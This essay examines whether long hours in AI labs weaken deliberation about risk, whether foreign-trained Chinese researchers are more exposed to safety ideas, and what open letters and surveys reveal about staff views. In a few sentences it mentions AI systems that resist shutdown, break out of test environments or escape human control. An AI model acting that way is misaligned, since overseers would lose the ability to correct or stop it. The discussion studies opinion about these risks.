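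These results are relevant because a model's safety can depend on whether someone changes a plan when a test goes badly. But the samples were very small, at 10 and 14 people, and gambling with a few francs is different from deciding whether to release a model.

How well the experiments apply also depends on how much sleep lab staff lose. Someone who works 70 hours a week and sleeps seven hours a night has seven hours a day left for meals, travel and family. At 90 hours of work, that falls to about four hours a day, and at 100 to less than three. Most people would probably start cutting their sleep somewhere in that range, so the experiments apply better to pushes of 90 hours or more than to a steady 70.

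*The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), by the Stanford economist John Pencavel, examines how much more work people get done when they work longer hours. It uses records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that. At 70 hours they produced little more than at 56.

In a later study, *Working Hours and Productivity* (2017), Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann found a milder version of the same effect at a Dutch call centre, where 1 percent more working time led to about 0.9 percent more calls answered. Most of these workers were part-time, which may be why the losses were small. Making shells and answering calls have little in common with AI research, where one good idea can be worth a month of work. Michael Leiter, an organisational psychologist, told SHRM, a human-resources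 association, that he expected creativity and precision to be low on a 996 schedule, but he didn't test this on researchers.

Hurry can affect even well-rested people. For *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Help was offered by five of the eight students who had a few minutes to spare, ten of the 22 who were due straight away, and only one of the ten who thought they were late.

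About half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded stranger. Darley and Batson concluded that the topic made no significant difference, though 53 percent of this group helped, against 29 percent of the rest. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that they favoured an effect of the topic. With groups this small, a different choice by two or three students would change the result.

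*Failure to Help When in a Hurry*, a 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues, found that hurry reduced helping mainly when students believed the experimenter badly needed them to arrive on time. This suggests that the hurried students felt obliged to both people and put the experimenter first, rather than that they were callous. An engineer with a release tomorrow and a vague worry about the model is in a similar position, except that the people waiting are colleagues and the possible victims are out of sight.

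### The argument, step by step

The case that long hours weaken a lab's thinking about risk needs five premises:

1. Many of the lab's researchers regularly work 70 hours a week or more. Interviews support this for several labs, though the exact figures are probably too high.
2. These hours leave researchers short of sleep or constantly in a hurry. This is likely at 90 hours and less certain at 70.
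3. Tired people are slower to revise a plan, and hurried people attend less to anything outside their task. The experiments support this, mostly with small samples.
4. Researchers in this state think less carefully about catastrophic risk or object less often. **No study has tested this step inside an AI lab.**
5. The lab makes worse decisions as a result. This depends on how much its leaders listen to staff in the first place.

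The untested step could fail for several reasons. The seminarians had a few seconds to react, but a researcher can return to a worry about AI after the deadline. Many people formed their opinion of extinction risk before they joined a lab, and a bad night's sleep is unlikely to change it. One alert person may also be enough to spot a problem in a release review, if that person is willing to speak and the others will listen.

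But deadlines at these labs follow one another closely, so the quiet week in which to think may never come. An engineer who wants to delay a model also has to collect evidence, write it up and persuade equally busy colleagues, on top of working the 70 hours. Fatigue seems more likely to reduce the number of objections than to change anyone's estimate of the danger. If so, staff at an overworked lab could be as worried as anyone else but look calmer. Fear would have the same effect, and the former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews as well as long hours, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether fatigue or fear was keeping staff quiet.

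A lab could test fairly easily whether long hours limit deliberation by counting the concerns that staff raise in each release review and comparing them with the hours those staff worked in the previous two weeks, based on building-entry records rather than their own estimates. Crises would confuse the comparison because they produce both long hours and real problems. A better design would be to give everyone two days off before some reviews, chosen at random.

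### Safety researchers work long hours too

But some of the people most committed to AI safety work as hard as anyone. The Wall Street Journal article opens with Josh Batson, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic and no longer had time for social media. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years, and thinks their research might prevent it, has a stronger reason to work weekends than someone who only wants a promotion.

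This is a good reply to the claim that long hours drive out concern, but a weaker one to the claim that they limit deliberation. Sincere safety researchers also get tired and can misread a test result at midnight, and Van Dongen's volunteers didn't notice their own decline.

How people spend their working hours may matter more than how many they work. Batson read his colleagues' theories and experiments on Anthropic's internal messaging system instead of using social media. That is a form of deliberation, and a researcher who spends 20 extra hours a week on it could think about risk more than someone who goes home at six. But nearly all of that material comes from people who passed the same culture interview. Long hours could make a lab's staff more thoughtful but also more alike, because they would have less time for friends who think the lab's work is deeply misguided.

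Longer hours don't consistently go with less concern about risk at the labs. Anthropic combines very long hours with the most open concern about catastrophe, while DeepSeek has the shortest reported hours and a founder who spoke to investors for four hours without mentioning the danger. These two labs differ in too many other ways to show that long hours make people more worried, but they make it hard to argue that long hours are the main reason some labs seem less worried than others.

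## Foreign-trained returnees, domestically trained researchers and exposure to safety ideas

Anthropic and DeepSeek also differ in where their researchers trained. Just over half of the DeepSeek researchers in the Hoover Institution's data had only Chinese affiliations. Most of the best-known writing about AI catastrophe comes from a few places in the United States and Britain, so one possible reason Chinese labs talk less about the danger is that many of their researchers have never come across the arguments. If so, returnees, who studied or worked abroad before coming back to work in China, should be more worried than domestically trained colleagues, whose whole recorded education and career has been in China.

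### Four meanings of exposure

Exposure to a safety idea can mean having encountered it, understood it, accepted it or acted on it. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves. Someone who has seen the phrase in a headline has encountered the idea, and someone who can explain why a chess-playing system might resist shutdown has understood it. Someone who expects real systems to behave this way has accepted it, and someone who delays a release because of it has acted on it.

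People can stop at any of these points. Yann LeCun knows the arguments for extinction risk well and rejects them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. He made clear at AGI-Next that he knows about the fear of AGI but won't let it stop progress. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Yet *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that his academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

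People can also accept an idea without having read about it. In Field's survey of AI experts, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, so at least 14 percent accepted something like the idea while knowing at most its name.

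When people go through the stages in order, a large gap between groups in who has come across an idea can become a small gap in who acts on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of returnees and 50 percent of domestically trained researchers have come across an idea. If, in both groups, half of those people understand it, half of those who understand it accept it, and a fifth of those who accept it act on it, then 4 percent of returnees and 2.5 percent of domestically trained researchers act on it.

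| Stage | Returnees | Domestically trained | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Understood | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Accepted | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| Acted on | 4% | 2.5% | 1.5 |

At a lab with DeepSeek's mix of careers, about 16 percent of staff would then accept the idea, compared with 12.5 percent at a lab that hired only domestically trained people. Outsiders would struggle to notice the difference. The gap would shrink more slowly if returnees were also more likely to get through each stage, for example because they had argued about the idea with people who believed it.

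### The exposure argument

The argument that foreign training makes Chinese labs more careful needs five premises:

1. The people who develop ideas about catastrophic AI risk mostly work in English-speaking research communities.
2. Studying or working abroad brings Chinese researchers into contact with these ideas.
3. Contact makes them more concerned.
4. Returnees bring their concern home, and some of their colleagues come to share it.
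5. Staff concern changes what a lab does.

Evidence about where people trained can't settle the fifth premise, which concerns labs everywhere. The other four are partly testable.

The first claim is broadly true. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the AI safety community as concentrated in the United States and Britain, with some members in Canada and the rest of Europe. A commenter on the article searched a map of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese institutions had more than a tenth of the papers. Most of these clusters dealt with explaining models' outputs or protecting models from manipulated inputs, which researchers can do without thinking about human extinction.

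But Chinese researchers don't have to study abroad to learn about safety ideas. Most safety papers are free online and in English, which Chinese AI researchers already read and publish in. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, probably the most influential book on the subject, came out in Chinese in 2015, a year after the English edition. Younger Chinese researchers also follow the debate on X, according to the same article.

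The second premise depends on when and where people went abroad. Robin Li, Baidu's head, studied and worked in the United States in the 1990s, when hardly anyone there discussed AI catastrophe. A student who arrived in 2024 would have had many more chances to hear about it. But most students are at universities rather than labs, and universities seem much less receptive to these ideas.

The best evidence for this is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating. Every interviewee from a frontier lab said the subject was regularly discussed at work. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".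 In Field's earlier survey, 70 percent of academics had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence".

A Chinese researcher could therefore spend five years at an American university and hear less about catastrophic risks from AI than a colleague who spent one year at OpenAI. Anyone who counts both as returnees will miss this difference.

### Surveys and interviews

The best comparison of researchers by where they trained is out of date. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Each answered only some of the questions, so the groups being compared are small.

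| Question | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety research (0 to 4) | 2.48 (56 people) | 1.98 (42 people) |
| Importance of making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.19 (31 people) | 2.53 (23 people) |
| Importance of preventing critical AI system failures (0 to 3) | 2.57 (43 people) | 2.58 (22 people) |

Graduates of Chinese universities were half a point less familiar with safety research, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. But they rated aligning AI with human values as slightly more important than the Americans did. The second gap is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may not be real. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who know less about safety research care less about its aims.

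Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents, on a five-point scale, how much more or less priority safety research should get. They found no significant difference between people with American first degrees and those with Asian ones. Across all respondents, each extra point of familiarity was associated with about a tenth of a point more support. At that rate, the half-point gap in familiarity would lower Chinese graduates' support by only a twentieth of a point.

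The survey has two serious limits. First, it defined safety research broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Someone could strongly support all this and still find the idea of human extinction from AI absurd. Second, most of the Chinese graduates were probably not living in China. Zhang and colleagues asked a question about either the American or the Chinese military only to people who did research in one of those countries. Chinese graduates gave 31 of the answers, but only ten answers came from China, so at least 21 of the Chinese graduates who answered were working in the United States.

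So the survey mostly compared American graduates with Chinese graduates who had already gone abroad. By the exposure argument, the Chinese graduates should have caught up, but they were still less familiar with safety research. We can learn almost nothing from the survey about researchers who had never left China.

The interviews by Field and colleagues offer more recent evidence, but very little of it. Field and colleagues report widespread scepticism about intelligence explosions in Chinese research communities, but quote only one person on this, a professor from China. The professor said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, think such an explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". They don't say how many of their 25 interviewees knew Chinese research well, and they call their data on international differences limited.

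None of the seven current frontier-lab researchers in the study worked for a Chinese lab. The professor clearly took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and expected companies to try to remove humans from AI research "by all means". The study found scepticism in Germany and Britain similar to that in China. If British researchers doubt intelligence explosions as much as Chinese ones do, language can't be the main reason, and Silicon Valley may be the exception.

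Ignorance of safety concepts isn't peculiar to China either. Of the 111 experts Field surveyed, 21 percent knew instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety, well or fairly well. Others had at least heard the name, though Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it. Field doesn't break the answers down by nationality, so the survey can't be used to rank countries. But most of the people Field contacted had published at a leading English-language conference, and many of those who replied didn't know the concept.

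*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey, with replies from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only about 3 percent named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI. Around 300 respondents worked in China, enough for a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't report their answers separately. The questionnaire was also available only in English, which probably put off some of the researchers with the least foreign experience.

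Chinese students give a better idea of what future recruits believe. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Existential risk ranked third among seven worries about AI, after surveillance and misinformation, according to a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the students ranked AI last when they compared it with other possible threats to human existence.

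These students had evidently encountered the idea of AI catastrophe while in China, and most were not very alarmed by it. Not all of them were computer scientists, and their views may have changed since 2024, but a lack of information doesn't seem to be the main reason for their optimism.

### What going abroad does to other attitudes

Political scientists and economists have spent longer studying a similar question, whether foreign education changes people's politics. In *Democracy and Foreign Education* (2009), Antonio Spilimbergo compared many countries over several decades and found that those whose students had trained in democracies tended to become more democratic, while training in other countries had no such effect. This fits the idea that returnees bring home what they learned abroad, but countries that were about to open up politically may also have sent more students to democracies.

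The same problem arises with individuals, because those who go abroad may already differ from those who stay. Yingjie Fan and colleagues' *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule* (2020) reports that first-year Chinese undergraduates who had only just arrived in the United States already favoured liberal democracy more than their peers in China did. Some of them then read racist comments about Chinese people and became more supportive of authoritarian rule. A hostile reception abroad can therefore push people away from their hosts' ideas. A Chinese researcher who mostly hears American safety advocates call for keeping chips away from China might react in the same way.

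An experiment inside China avoids much of the selection problem. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship. Access alone had almost no effect, because most students didn't use it to read foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a while, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and opinions changed a good deal. They passed some of what they learned to other students, but the effect was small.

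The experiment bears on three of the premises. Access to an idea may do little unless something makes people pay attention to it, sustained attention can change minds, and those who change their minds may not change many others. Field's one short reading, which hardly changed anyone's views, was closer to access alone than to sustained attention. But political news differs from AI safety in an important way, because censorship had kept these students from facts that were hard to dispute once they saw them, whereas AI experts who know all the arguments about catastrophe still disagree.

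Returnees have also selected themselves twice, first by leaving and then by coming back. As an invented example, suppose study in the United States raises the share of Chinese researchers who are concerned about catastrophe from 25 to 40 percent, but only 30 percent of the concerned researchers return to China, compared with 50 percent of the others, because they would rather work near people who share their worry. Only about 29 percent of returnees would then be concerned. Study abroad could therefore change many minds even if returnees are about as likely to be concerned as researchers who never left.

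### What returnees bring home

Returnees can bring home ambition as well as caution. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI, has had about as much contact with American thinking about AI as anyone in China. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that he wants to build AGI, and describes this as a sign that Chinese companies are shifting away from practical applications. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November he was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

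This shouldn't be surprising, because people who believe in AGI often have both hopes and fears about it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5 percent of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of the others. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A returnee who persuades colleagues in Beijing that AGI is coming could therefore make them more worried about it, more eager to build it quickly, or both.

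Zhou Bowen fits the exposure argument better. He earned his doctorate in Colorado, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, and now directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. But he may not have picked up the idea in the United States. He presented the 45-degree rule soon after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph in a blog post, which he could have read anywhere.

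At Peking University, returnees and domestically trained researchers seem to have worked together. In 2023 a group there led the writing of *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, a long review of alignment research. Yang Yaodong, a senior researcher in the group, had taken his doctorate in London, while the review's first author, Ji Jiaming, was a doctoral student in Beijing. Field drew on this review when choosing which safety terms to ask experts about, and many of those experts did not recognise concepts that it explains.

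### Warnings from inside China

The best-known figures don't follow the pattern one would expect if ideas about catastrophe reached China mainly through returnees, which is that people who trained at home would seldom warn about it.

| Person | Training and work | Public position on AI danger |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Doctorate in Colorado, then IBM in the US | Safety should keep pace with capability |
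| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | Tsinghua, with two years at the University of Illinois | People would lose control of machines more intelligent than they are |
| Huang Tiejun, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | All degrees from universities in Wuhan | Signed the 2023 call for a pause |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | All degrees from Beijing University of Technology | Warned the UN Security Council of extinction risk in 2023 |
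| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Tsinghua, then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | Fear must not stop progress |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Tsinghua, then a doctorate at Princeton and OpenAI | Wants to build AGI |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Never studied or worked outside mainland China, according to Tan | Did not raise the subject in four hours with investors |

Seven famous people are not a representative sample, and Huang and Zeng may have spent time abroad that doesn't show in their degrees. Still, Huang and Zeng don't fit easily with the idea that concern about extinction comes from a foreign education. In 2015 Huang was already writing about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself. He was mostly hopeful, though unsure "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI and how to defend against them.

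Zhang's foreign experience also explains little, because he went to Illinois around 1980, decades before the modern field of AI safety existed. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of much simpler ones. He meant that neural networks are hard to predict and correct. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

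Most advocates of the exposure argument would point to Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, three senior figures at Tsinghua who joined Western scientists in a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. All three have American doctorates. They may have learned to worry about AI while studying there, but foreign training also gives people the contacts and the English to join such an article. A domestically trained researcher with the same fears but no foreign contacts would be much less likely to be invited.

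Chinese research on AI safety has spread beyond a few famous people. In the six months to spring 2024, Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, and 11 groups wrote a substantial part of them. Researchers can also meet foreign specialists without studying abroad. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, reports that Chinese and American experts have continued unofficial talks on subjects including loss of control over AI.

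### Loss of control in official language

Chinese leaders have begun to use some of the same terms. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of such AI-specific risks. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a stronger warning, though it did not call for slower development. According to jacquesthibs, it said that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

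Arcesati notes that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks of AI in September, one of them a threat to the political regime. An engineer in Hangzhou who reads about "loss of control" in the official press may therefore think of censorship or hacking before an AI that resists shutdown.

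Officials also tend to present the danger as manageable. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers warn about. CNA's version of the article adds that these policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. National standards already cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. Someone who learned about the danger from these sources might reasonably conclude that the government had it under control.

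Companies' documents show a similar mixture. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares Western and Chinese texts and finds that both discuss how hard it is to understand what happens inside a model. The Chinese company SenseTime writes of an "interpretability risk". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites earlier research that found Chinese labs acknowledged the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. The labs had evidently met the idea and probably understood it, so a lack of exposure can't fully explain why they had not done more.

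Public statements are an uncertain guide to what people in China believe. Speakers generally avoid contradicting the Party, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* suggests that officials who promote AI as an economic engine may also be silencing pessimists. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many of the warnings it collects came from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not publicized abroad. Those speakers were probably not just trying to impress foreigners.

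We think the exposure argument is less plausible now than it was in 2019, when Chinese graduates did seem to know less about safety research. By late 2026, a researcher who has never left China can read about extinction in a Party journal, alignment in a review from Peking University and the rest of the debate online. Foreign experience may still affect how well researchers understand the arguments and whether they find them convincing. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would be a disagreement about how far AI can go, and more information alone might not resolve it.

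### Comparing colleagues in one lab

None of these surveys compares returnees with domestically trained colleagues at the same lab, which would be the most direct test. The Hoover data come closest, because they identify which DeepSeek authors have foreign affiliations, but they record careers, not opinions. A researcher could send those authors a short private questionnaire in Chinese. The researcher would need to ask separately whether they had come across particular ideas, could explain them, believed them and had ever changed their work because of them, and should also ask whether they had been at a university or a lab abroad, and in which years.

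Even a clear difference between returnees and domestically trained researchers might only show that different kinds of people go abroad. A change in American visa policy could help test this. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to many graduate students from Chinese universities that it linked to the military, so some students who would have gone to America stayed in China for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. A researcher could compare AI graduates of those universities from just before and just after the change, and use graduates of unaffected universities in the same years to account for the pandemic. If the earlier graduates now worry more about catastrophe, and the unaffected universities show no such gap, study abroad probably changed some graduates' views.

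## What open letters and surveys show about agreement on risk

No published study compares what colleagues at one lab think about AI risk, so outsiders mostly judge opinion inside the labs by what staff say in public, including in open letters. An open letter shows only that some people were willing to sign one text. Commentators have tended to read more into these letters, which look like the best of the public evidence because some have hundreds of signatures, many with names and job titles.

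### Three kinds of agreement

Private agreement means that staff hold similar views and would say so if nobody could identify them. To measure it, a researcher needs confidential answers from nearly everyone at a lab or from a random sample, because people who volunteer their opinions may differ from those who don't.

Public agreement means that people say the same thing where colleagues, managers or reporters can hear them. To interpret signatures, speeches and posts as evidence of it, a researcher also needs to know how many people had the chance to speak and what they risked by speaking.

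Sometimes the only evidence of agreement is that no one objected. Staff may be silent because they agree, but also because they are afraid, tired, indifferent or unaware of the decision. A useful record would list the decisions that staff knew about and could have opposed, how many staff opposed each one, and what happened to them afterwards.

Suppose ten engineers are preparing to release a model, and eight of them privately think it needs another month of testing. When their manager asks whether anyone objects, nobody speaks, because each of the eight assumes that the others are happy with the date. An outsider would think the team unanimously supported the date, when most of its members privately agree that the release should wait.

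Public statements can also understate concern. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. By contrast, at a lab whose culture interview covers AI safety, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer not to say so.

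### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the short letter of 28 July 2026 that Mowshowitz reproduces in full, says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

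Signers therefore endorsed some claims about risk, but fairly vague ones. A "real risk" could be 1 percent or 50 percent, and someone who thinks the world "may need" more time might still expect that it won't. Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous, and he approves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dislikes the ambiguity. Soares suspects readers will think of models breaking out of test environments, while some signers mean machines replacing humanity.

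Seventy signers left comments, which akrolsmir copied along with the names, and they disagree about a great deal:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down.
- Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely ones.
- Danny Sawyer of Google warns that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least follow proper research.
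- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his endorsement conflicted because he distrusts governments with technology this powerful.
- Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had talked to don't want a pause. That can't be true of all the signers, because David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, commented that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

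Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and so did Coxon, who resigned in protest about six weeks later. Both men think the danger is serious. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. They disagree about what a company should do in the meantime, which the letter didn't address.

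### Who signed, and out of how many

The copy of the letter that akrolsmir made on the day of publication lists 1,134 people, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes his figures.

| Employer | Signatures in akrolsmir's copy | Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Share |
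|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The other 18 people in the copy worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, and one anonymous signer worked at Mistral.

Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatories the next day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The software developer and blogger Willison put the count at 1,324 by 2 August. Reports in September still gave "more than 1,300", so most people who were going to sign seem to have done so within a week.

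Trask's shares are rough because nobody outside the companies knows the right headcounts. LinkedIn's figures rely on people's own profiles, which may be out of date. Another count puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees. If that is right, nearly 8 percent of its staff signed, and Anthropic's share is about one and a quarter times OpenAI's, not about three times.

For Google, Trask used Google DeepMind's headcount, but anyone at Google could sign, and one signer was a security executive at Google Cloud. All of Google has about 187,000 employees, according to Lee (2026), and 199 signatures would be about 0.1 percent of them. The share among people who build and test frontier models matters most for AI risk. It must be higher than 0.1 percent, but the list doesn't give enough job titles to calculate it. Similarly, Meta's 62 signers would be about 2 percent of the roughly 3,000 people in its superintelligence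 division in late 2025, but they include a software engineer from Reality Labs, which makes headsets.

Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Trask put the three companies' overall signing rate at about 4 percent, and Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed. This fits the claim by Samuel Marks of Anthropic that concern rises with rank. But the organisers had good reason to approach famous people first, and a chief scientist can sign with less worry about their career than a new engineer.

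### Why one signature in ten is not a consensus

Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the letter showed "strong consensus" across the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described America's AI architects as converging on a "chilling consensus". The signatures can't establish that most staff support the request, though Johnston and Axios may be right that most do.

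At Anthropic, about 90 percent of staff did not sign. If none of them agreed with the letter, support was just under 10 percent, and if all of them did, it was 100 percent. To narrow this range, someone would have to know how often people who agree with a letter actually sign it. If nobody signs without agreeing, then:

share who agree = share who sign ÷ chance that someone who agrees signs

If one in five of those who agreed with the letter signed it, about 49 percent of Anthropic's staff agreed with it. If only one in ten signed, the figure is about 98 percent. Either rate is plausible, because the letter collected most of its signatures over a few days in July, and some people were on holiday, some never saw the link and some dislike petitions on principle.

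Some of the most worried people may also have refused to sign. Soares objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it presents AI as a good thing that merely needs extra care. An employee who shared his view might have found the letter too mild to sign, and counting signatures would not distinguish that employee from a colleague who found it alarmist.

The chance of signing probably differs between labs as well. People often hear about a letter from friends and teammates, and this one was already circulating before publication, according to The Next Web. Suppose a third of the staff at each of two labs would sign if shown the letter, but it reaches 30 percent of people at the first lab and 10 percent at the second. Then 10 percent of staff at the first lab and 3.3 percent at the second will sign. These invented numbers almost exactly match Trask's gap between Anthropic and OpenAI,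 even though staff opinion in the example is the same at both labs.

Employers' attitudes affected how hard it was to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so staff at those companies could sign without defying their employer. That may have made signing easier for people who agreed, but it may also have attracted a few who mainly wanted to please their managers. The pressure to sign can't have been overwhelming, since about nine in ten people at Anthropic didn't, even though their chief executive did. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg complained about "doom" the same day, signing probably took more courage.

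The share of signers who stayed anonymous is a rough measure of how nervous people were. About 24 percent chose anonymity in July 2026. In June 2024, according to The Hill, six of the 13 current and former employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) did. That letter criticised AI companies for silencing staff and said that some of its signers reasonably feared retaliation. The lower share in 2026 is consistent with people hiding their names less when their employer approves. But 13 people is a very small sample, and people might also stay anonymous to avoid abuse from strangers online.

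### What no signatures can show

The list of signers from 28 July includes nobody from xAI, its parent SpaceX, or any Chinese lab. Anonymous signers are listed with their employer's name, so none of them are xAI staff.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the lack of xAI signatures. If its staff had signed at the 1.9 percent rate that Trask calculated for Google, a company of 1,200 would have produced about 23 signatures. A group of only 300 would have produced about six, and if each person had decided independently, the chance of none would be well under 1 percent. The true chance is higher because people are more likely to sign once a colleague has. Still, something probably made xAI different. Its staff may have been less worried, afraid of annoying Musk, or outside the circles where the letter was shared. Some of the most worried may have been among the many who left earlier that year.

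DeepSeek's absence is much less informative because its research team has little more than 100 people. Even if its researchers were as willing to sign as Google's, we would expect about two signatures from 100 people, and there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of none.

They also had a strong reason not to sign, because the letter is a request to the US government. An employee in Hangzhou would have been asking that government, which restricts the chips their company can buy, to lead an effort that might slow the company down. They could favour an international agreement and still think signing this letter was unwise or pointless. A fairer test would be a similar letter in Chinese, addressed to the Chinese government or to both governments.

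### A harder request: the October 2025 statement

Nine months earlier, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published its Statement on Superintelligence, which asked for far more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Almost 65,000 people signed it, including musicians, politicians and eight Nobel laureates, according to the institute's newsletter.

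Very few signatories came from frontier labs. The Future of Life Institute counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in the companies' leadership. It found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud division. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed.

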